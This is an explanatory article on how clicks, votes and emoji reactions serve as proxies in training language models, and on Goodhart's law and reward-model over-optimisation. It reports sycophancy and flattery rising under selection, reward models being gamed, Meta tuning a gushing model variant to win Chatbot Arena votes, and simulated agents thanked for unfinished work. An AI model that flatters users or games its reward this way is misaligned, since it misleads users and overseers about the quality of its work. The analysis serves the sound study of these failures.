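# Engagement signals in AI training: how clicks, votes and reactions stand in for what users want, and how selecting on them narrows a model's output

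## What are engagement signals, and how do they decide what a model learns?

An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as a click, vote, emoji reaction, reply or return visit, that somebody treats as evidence of what the user wants. Websites have long used these signals to decide which posts, products or videos to show. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use them to decide which text a model learns from and which version of a model to release to the public. Used this way, the signal is a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute for what one cares about. That is closer to the user's considered preference, or what they would endorse on reflection, than to what they click or react to in the moment.

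### How a language model is made

Developers first gather an enormous body of text, largely from the internet, and clean it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, they often filter out harmful material and duplicates and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict that text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 3 when p is 0.05. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, over billions or trillions of examples and for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the manner of its training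 data but has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a character. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by prediction, but from ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, the developers' system rates them, and training then makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

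The ratings have to come from somewhere. A program can check a sum, but no simple program can check whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, and for cases like that developers train a reward model: a model that predicts how people will judge or react to a response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the intuition behind it, which is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. So developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they choose. The usual formula for turning choices into scores, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

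P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy": the choices stand in for what people value, and accuracy in predicting the choices stands in for how good a chatbot the scores will eventually produce.

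### Kinds of signal

Some user actions, such as a vote, a thumbs-up or a written complaint, are meant as feedback. Others, such as a click, time spent on a page, a further message or a visit the next day, are incidental to what the user was doing. People react both to what other people wrote and to a model's own responses.

| | On human-written content | On a model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Upvote on a forum answer, star rating, "like" on a post | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down, heart emoji, written feedback, picking one of two replies |
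| Incidental | Click on a search result, time spent reading, purchase | Continuing the chat, asking for a new reply, moving the mouse over the text, returning the next day |

Researchers more often use the terms explicit and implicit feedback, but they disagree on how to distinguish them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, count a thumbs-up as explicit and reserve "implicit" for traces such as mouse movements, which they logged about ten times a second while people read chatbot answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call a heart emoji implicit, although the user has to press and hold the message and select the heart.

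*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, points out that incidental signals such as purchase records and viewing habits contain little evidence of what people dislike. Someone who never watched a film may have hated the idea of it or may never have heard of it. Deliberate signals can have much the same gap in practice, even though a thumbs-down records dislike directly. Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, and about 99.9% of responses received none. The 0s therefore include both bad answers and good ones whose readers never use emoji.

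### Four points of entry

Engagement signals can first affect a model when developers choose its pretraining text. A developer with forum posts and their vote counts can keep only the posts above some threshold, or repeat popular ones more often, so that the model learns to predict the kind of text readers voted for. This does not require a reward model. The voters may never have used a chatbot, and they were judging posts as contributions to a discussion, which may not be the same as judging their worth as training material.

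Signals can also supply pairs of better and worse answers. Two replies to the same forum question with different vote totals make a pair, and so do two chatbot responses shown side by side when the product asks the user to pick one. Lambert notes that image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and that the companies fine-tune on the users' selections. A pair records only which answer ranked higher, so the better answer may still be wrong. Developers can train a reward model on the pairs, or skip that step and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

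A thumbs-up on its own rates one response rather than comparing two, so developers can use it to train a different sort of reward model, one that estimates the probability that a response will get a thumbs-up. They can then use that model for rejection sampling or reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the language model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers train the language model on the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves to determine each update, so low-scoring responses can also affect what the model learns. The distinction is blurry, since the reinforcement learning that Han and colleagues ran consisted largely of repeatedly picking the best of four responses.

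Finally, a company can use a signal to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, it assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in thumbs or return visits comes either from the model or from chance. When a signal is rare, chance alone can produce a sizeable difference. Han and colleagues gave each version at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts would yield roughly a thousand hearts, and a difference between versions smaller than about 9% would be within the usual margin of error. OpenAI says the figures it consults before a launch include thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

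How finely an engagement signal selects depends heavily on where it enters training. An A/B test is used to choose once between two whole models, while a reward model inside the training loop constantly selects among individual responses. Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 updates of 128 examples each, or over a million selections, shared among separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts.

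### From a tap to a changed model

Suppose someone chatting with one of Meta's AI characters likes a reply and taps the thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on how Meta trained the models behind these characters, gives enough detail to trace what happens to that tap.

The product logs the reaction and the conversation before it. The developers use many such records to train a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The classifier takes the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the response, and outputs the probability u that the user will give a thumbs-up. The loss is −log u if the user gave a thumbs-up and −log(1 − u) if not. Training on a thumbs-up therefore raises u for that response and, because the classifier generalises, for similar ones.

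Reactions are so rare that developers may raise their share of the data before training. To build the equivalent model for hearts, Han and colleagues used a million examples and raised the share with a heart from about 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a response that such a model rates at 50% would draw a heart less than 1% of the time in live use. This hardly matters for selection, because picking the best of several responses only requires the scores to be in the right order.

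Next, the developers at Meta take recent prompts from user conversations. For each prompt, they choose a suitable language model, generate several candidate responses and score them. The main score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The ranking also uses the thumbs-up probability and a similar estimate of whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. If the best candidate clears a threshold, it joins the training set; otherwise, the prompt is dropped. Supervised fine-tuning on this set, mixed with safety data and other material, makes the model more likely to produce responses like the selected ones.

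After further training, the company runs an A/B test for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. If the new model replaces the current one, users' reactions to its replies go into the next round of data. The original tap was recorded as a 1, which left out whatever the user meant by it, such as gratitude or a polite way of ending the chat. It very slightly changed a scoring rule that the developers then applied to responses in other conversations, but it didn't change the reply the user had reacted to.

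### Why developers want users' reactions

The alternative is to pay people to judge responses. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for preference data at around $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what the buyer wants. Larger programmes cost millions. Users' reactions, by contrast, are a by-product of a service the company already runs. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a large product can make up for that in volume. At one heart per thousand messages, 100 million messages yield 100,000 hearts.

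Reactions also stay more current than bought preference data, because users are reacting to whichever model is live. Lambert writes that preference data works best when it concerns responses from the model in training or a close relative, and that bought data goes stale as the model changes. Results from Nie and colleagues suggest how quickly this can happen. One of their reward models agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the latest batch it had learned from, but on only 57.2% in a batch from the following month, where guessing would give 50%. A steady supply of new reactions makes this less of a problem, though each new reward model still has to catch up with the latest ones.

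Han and colleagues argue that training on expert annotators optimises for preferences that researchers have defined in advance, while real users have goals, contexts and values that the annotators may not share. This seems right, and Lambert likewise treats it as an open question whether labels that people produce at work carry over to end users. But even if annotators are an imperfect proxy, a heart is not necessarily a better one, and if a few percent of users supply all the thumbs ratings, "real users" means a small, self-selected group. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise user satisfaction directly. Nie and colleagues, at the same company, kept annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering and the annotations were easier to control.

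Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts for each user, faced the shortage of ratings much earlier. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) asked whether observed behaviour could replace explicit ratings, which are hard to gather. Search engines also came to train their rankings on clicks. Users of both services had to pick from a list to get anything out of it, so ordinary use produced the data. A chatbot typically gives one answer, and Chang and colleagues observe that users seldom follow any links in it. Chatbot developers therefore have to use thumbs ratings, emoji reactions, continued conversations and whatever else they can record.

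A recommender uses engagement signals to reorder things that already exist, whereas training a language model on the same signals changes the text that the model produces, potentially for all its users at once. This raises two separate questions: whether the signals track what people want, and how selecting on them affects the variety of the model's output.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) illustrates on a small scale why it is not obvious that users' reactions show what they want. The experiments fine-tuned small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted, with simulated users supplying the reactions. In one set of tasks, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the job. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which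 the customers had thanked the agent. The thanks were sincere, but they could not show whether the job was done because the customers did not know.

Kongsilp suggests more tentatively that unbalanced training may have narrowed the model's skills, which is related to but distinct from a narrowing of style or opinion. Rejection sampling shows how selection can narrow style. If a reward model scores cheerful replies even slightly higher than equally good dry ones, then whenever both are among the candidates, the cheerful reply enters the training set instead of the dry one.

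## How well do clicks, votes and reactions measure what people want?

Suppose that one answer on a forum has 400 votes and another answer to the same question has 40. A developer who concludes that people want more text like the first answer is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The people who reacted had seen the alternatives.
2. They judged independently of one another.
3. They represent the people who did not react.
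4. What people react to in the moment matches their considered preference.

If all four are true, engagement is a good guide to what people want. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and researchers have tested them separately, mostly on search engines and social media.

### Exposure

People click on search results near the top of the page partly because of their position. One reason for this position bias is that people don't click on results they haven't noticed. Suppose that 90% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the sixth. If the first appeals to one in five of the people who see it and the sixth appeals to half, the first gets clicks from 18% of users and the sixth from only 10%. A search engine that ranked by clicks would then leave the less appealing result at the top, where it would continue to attract clicks.

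Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eye movements during web searches and compared their clicks with manual judgments of how relevant the results were. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A click is hard to interpret as an absolute judgment that a result is relevant, but the relative preferences they derived from clicks were reasonably accurate on average. Someone who clicks on the third result has probably seen and skipped the first two, so the click is evidence that they preferred the third. It is not evidence about the eighth result, which they may never have seen.

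Forum votes have a similar problem, since an answer posted within the hour has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. Chatbot users typically see one reply, so no list distorts their reaction, but they also have nothing to compare the reply with. A thumbs-up shows that the reply was good enough to react to, and the user cannot know whether the model could have written a better one. Asking users to choose between two replies provides a comparison, though only between those two.

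### Independence

Voters can usually see the score so far, so a few early votes that later voters followed may account for much of a high score. Seeing popular comments gain more votes doesn't show whether this happens, because good comments would gain votes anyway. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site whose users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, so that the groups differed on average only in that vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

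The fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. With that average increase, a comment that would have finished on 8 would finish on 10 because of one vote unrelated to its content. Fake downvotes led to some further downvotes, but other users responded by upvoting the comments, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run.

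Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the upvote merely attracted more generous voters. The researchers followed the same users over time and found that the share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who mainly wants technical answers, although nobody has established why the subjects differ.

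Users may not correct unfair downvotes on every site. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes a similar experiment on Reddit posts in which, on average, one random upvote raised a post's score and one random downvote lowered it. However, the downvote did not reduce a post's chance of reaching a very high score. Votes on Reddit help determine where a post appears, so some of the votes' effect may be position bias.

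Experiments on music downloads suggest that herding can distort a ranking only so far. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured a song's quality by its success among listeners who could not see what others had chosen, and compared this with its success among listeners who could. According to *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, a blog post that discusses the research, the top songs never flopped and the bottom ones never became big hits, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. On this evidence, if one answer gets 400 votes and another gets 40, the gap probably reflects something about the answers themselves. But a single early vote can lead to a gap of ten votes to eight, so a developer who turns every such pair into a training example will include many in which the winner is close to random.

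### Who reacts, and to what

Reactions are rare. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart, and *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* roughly estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. A large volume of data can make up for this rarity, but it doesn't correct for users reacting far more readily in some conversations than in others. Han and colleagues observe that hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

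A made-up example shows how much this can skew the data. Suppose that 5% of messages belong to affectionate conversations and 1% of these get a heart, while only 0.05% of other messages do. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta, but about half of all hearts come from the affectionate conversations.

When developers compare only replies to the same prompt, as they do in rejection sampling, they avoid the crudest error, which is favoring replies simply because they come from affectionate conversations. The reward model is still biased, though, because it learned which replies get hearts largely from those conversations and applies the same standard to replies about tax or plumbing.

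### One person, two preferences

Even a user who sees every alternative, ignores the crowd and always reacts may do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, which the guest may not have wanted at all. The same inference would probably be right if the bowl had held salad.

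Kleinberg and colleagues model the user of an online feed as having an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. If the current item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, which makes them close to considered preferences.

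Each item is worth v on average while system 2 is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent on something else. The content's span, q, is the probability that system 2's interest continues after each item. Its moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

A visit then has two phases. System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but stays for as long as system 1 keeps finding the items appealing. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives

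items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects negative net value stays away, so both quantities are zero. The table shows some cases with W set to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
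| Each item is worth more | 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

Longer-lasting interest and extreme moreishness both lead to visits of 20 items, but the user gains 20 from the first and nothing from the second. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. It would also miss a rise in the value of each item from 2 to 3, which doubles what the user gets from a visit but doesn't change its length, because v is not in the formula for items per visit. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero just past the level in the bottom row, because the user would quit altogether.

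Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by a for each unit of p. Some moreishness then benefits system 2 if a is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.1 in the starting case. With a at 0.4, the best value of p is 0.5, where a visit lasts 11 items and is worth 11. Engagement keeps rising well past that point, to about 24 items per visit, where visits are worth nothing. Raising engagement on such content therefore helps the user at first and then makes visits worth less. More generally, maximising engagement helps where the platform's available changes mainly increase span or value, but is a poor guide to what benefits the user where they mainly increase moreishness.

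This result is theoretical, so it cannot show how often real platforms are in the bad case. It also assumes that the items are independent of each other and that users can predict what a visit will be worth to them. Still, the platform in the model fails even though it is trying to make its users happy, because it can observe only what they do.

Among chatbot signals, continued conversation is the closest to session length. A user may send another message because the last reply was useful, because it left something out or because the chat is hard to stop. A heart requires a deliberate press, which leaves more room for reflection, but a user may give one to a flattering reply and later wish it had been franker.

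### What users of Twitter said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

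The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts may well want an angry timeline. Comparing that set with the algorithm's selection separates what the algorithm adds from what the user's choices would have produced.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations), and the algorithm's selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. So a ranking that clearly increased engagement matched users' stated preferences only very slightly better overall and somewhat worse on politics, though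 both differences are fairly small.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers about them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are evidently an imperfect measure too, since a quick answer about a tweet may differ from what someone would endorse after thinking it over. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

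Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform after it was renamed X. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring and tradition, and compared these with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched the users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). For what the algorithm amplified, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.15.

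When the researchers looked at each kind of engagement separately, likes and reposts correlated with users' values at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, plausibly because people often reply in order to disagree. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its algorithm may have learned most from the action that fits users' values least. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

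They also found that a post's total likes and reposts matched a user's values less well than that user's own likes and reposts did. This matters for language models because a developer who trains one model for everybody usually pools all users' reactions.

### Votes and reasoning on question-and-answer sites

Forum answers are closer than tweets to what people want from a chatbot. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, gathered 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels of engagement. This removes differences between questions, but not the advantage of an early answer or a well-known author.

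A language model scored the answers on logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readability, framing and memorable phrases). On a subset of questions, its rankings agreed closely with those of human raters. Among the real answers, votes had a positive association with affect and expression and a weak negative association with logic.

Zhang and colleagues also asked four language models to write answers aimed at each level of engagement. The higher the target, the more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification the models added. The researchers trained a simple predictor to recover the target level from the scores of these answers. It was almost perfect on other model-written answers (rank correlation 0.95) but no better than chance on real ones (−0.07). A predictor trained on real answers still worked fairly well on the models'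 answers (0.76). The models evidently followed a consistent pattern when writing answers meant to be more engaging, but that pattern differed from what voters favored.

This could mean that the models misjudge their readers, or that votes are a poor measure of what readers value in an answer. We can't tell which from the associations, because they don't show that emotional language causes votes or that reasoning reduces them. Some questions, for instance, call for a personal story. But Zhang and colleagues also had 100 annotators compare the models' ordinary answers with real ones and choose which they would like or endorse. The annotators chose the model's answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. When the researchers rewrote the models' answers to cut passages that explained too much, the share rose to 67.4%, but the margins of error overlap.

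Readers who saw two answers side by side often preferred the more heavily reasoned one, even though forum votes did not favour such text. These readers were annotators, not the people who had voted, and saying which answer one would "like" is itself a quick reaction, so their choices are hardly a direct measure of considered preference. Still, the result suggests that the models' tendency to give reasons is not simply a mistake for votes to correct.

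Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a given user's posts of lower-quality news attracted more engagement than the same user's posts of better news. Because the comparison is between posts by the same person, follower count is unlikely to explain the difference. Readers may enjoy low-quality news and want more of it, but the finding gives developers little reason to expect that selecting for popular news will also select for accurate news.

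### Where the signals do well

Engagement is sometimes a reasonable sign of quality. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. Students usually look for a tutorial on purpose rather than watch one on impulse, can try several, and soon notice if an explanation leaves them unable to solve the problem. Position bias and herding could still keep them from finding a newer and better tutorial.

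The same reasoning suggests that a reaction is more reliable when users can check the result themselves, for example by running the code that a chatbot wrote. Simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiments could not check, and thanked an agent for work it had not done.

The most direct evidence in favour of chatbot reactions comes from Meta. Han and colleagues examined whether people's reactions on their first day with Meta AI were associated with retention, meaning that they were still active 8 to 14 days later. After controlling for several other factors, including the number of prompts on the first day, they found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Odds are the number of people who stay divided by the number who leave,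 so if half of all users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do.

All three signals point in the hoped-for direction, which counts in their favour. The effect is modest, however, because a ten-percentage-point increase means one extra heart for every ten messages, and the average is one per thousand. The analysis also cannot show that better replies were responsible, since people who are friendly or who already like the product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

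Retention is a form of engagement, so the finding is that one engagement signal predicts another. Neither signal comes from asking users what they thought of the replies. Retention is probably still a better proxy for what users want than session length. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, which suggests that retention and stated preference overlap. The two-selves model also favors retention, because in it the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a decision to visit shows only that the visit is worth at least as much to the user as the alternative. The user in the bottom row of the table gains nothing from visiting but is still willing, if only just, to come back.

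## Why does selecting harder on an imperfect signal stop helping?

If hearts are even a rough sign of a good reply, picking the best of four replies by predicted hearts should beat picking one at random. Picking the best of 4,000 is sometimes better still. But the harder a developer selects, the more the result depends on how the signal differs from the goal, and the replies can stop improving or get worse while their predicted hearts keep rising.

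This effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause the effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but differ in how much damage they do.

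### Selecting for luck

Selecting for a high score on a proxy also selects for the error in it, an effect called regressional Goodhart. A forum answer's score depends on both its quality and luck, such as whether the first few readers were generous. The top answer out of many is therefore probably both good and lucky.

Let V be the true value of a response and E the error, so that the proxy is P = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent and normal with mean 0, V has variance 1 and E has variance 4. Only a fifth of the variance in P then comes from V, and

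expected V given P = P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = P/5

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. P has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so the best of 100 candidates by P has an average P of 5.61 and an average V of 5.61/5, or 1.12. Selecting on V directly would give an average V of 2.51.

| Candidates | Winner's average P | Winner's average V | Average V if V were visible |
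|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy helps much less than it appears to, because four fifths of the winner's score is luck. But it always helps, delivering about 45% of the possible gain whether there are four candidates or 10,000. The diminishing returns in the third column would occur even with a perfect measure. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course, Lambert tells students that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." That is too strong for this case, where the only problem is that the score overstates how good the winner is.

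*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for its noise. In the example, this means dividing each score by five, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, as when one answer has three upvotes from three voters and another has 90 from 100.

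### Selecting past the useful range

A proxy may track the goal well over the range that people have observed and badly outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Suppose users like some warmth in a reply, and let f be the amount of flattery. Each unit of flattery adds one unit to the proxy, but its true value to the user is

f − f²/4

At f = 0.5 the true value is 0.44, close to the proxy value. A developer whose data contained only mildly flattering replies would reasonably conclude that flattery is good for users. The true value peaks at 1 when f = 2, returns to zero at f = 4 and falls to −3 at f = 6, while the proxy keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same problem in machine learning, where a simple formula fits the observed data because the higher-order terms are small in that region, and selection then moves to a region where they are large.

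Rejection sampling picks only from the current model's replies, so a single round may add little flattery. But the developers then train on the selected replies, and the next round starts from a more flattering model. If each round adds 0.5 to f, the first four rounds help users, the next four undo the benefit, and the ninth leaves users worse off than with no flattery. The proxy rises by 0.5 every round, so a developer who watches only the proxy would notice nothing unusual at round five. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

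### Interventions and opponents

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated until someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, satisfied users tend to come back the next day, so return visits are some evidence of satisfaction. If the company starts sending everyone a daily reminder, more people will return, but the chatbot will be no better. A return visit will also be weaker evidence of satisfaction than before, because some people will only be responding to the reminder.

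Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who knows the measure and has a different goal. The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place in the ranking. Lambert recounts that the entry was a variant tuned for Arena voters, with long, gushing answers full of emoji, and that the model Meta released placed far down the list when the site later ranked it. The site changed its policies in response. Visitors were presumably voting as sincerely as before, but their votes had become a worse guide to the released model because Meta had tuned a different one to win them.

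### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so these OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

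They tried two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n selection generates n responses and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, as in rejection sampling but without the training step. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To put both on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new responses, and zero means no change. For best-of-n it is

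KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, or 0.64 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for √KL and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they found that these formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

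The flattery formula is the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 1/4. With those invented constants, the ideal n would be about 150, and selection would do net harm only beyond about 24 million candidates. It would take that many because d grows only with the square root of log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

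The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. As the table of candidates illustrates, independent normal error cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

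Developers commonly reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, to keep the model close to where it started. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

For engagement signals, the main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that it treats the gold model as correct by definition. They acknowledge that the gap between labels and what people actually intend is another source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. If the labels are hearts, the curves show what happens when a reward model mispredicts hearts. A reward model that predicted hearts perfectly would remove that problem, but getting a heart would still not be the same as giving people what they want.

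### What later work changed

Experiments with human labels show a similar divergence. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes how Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This comparison can reveal over-optimisation, but it cannot detect a bias that both halves share, because they came from the same source. Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward itself is flawed.

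*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used as the gold standard. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for response length, a common target of over-optimisation, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

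Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data matters. They analyse a simplified world in which the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain cannot exceed

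σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the original model brings no more benefit, because the developer cannot determine from the data which direction to move in. This limit does not by itself imply that results get worse.

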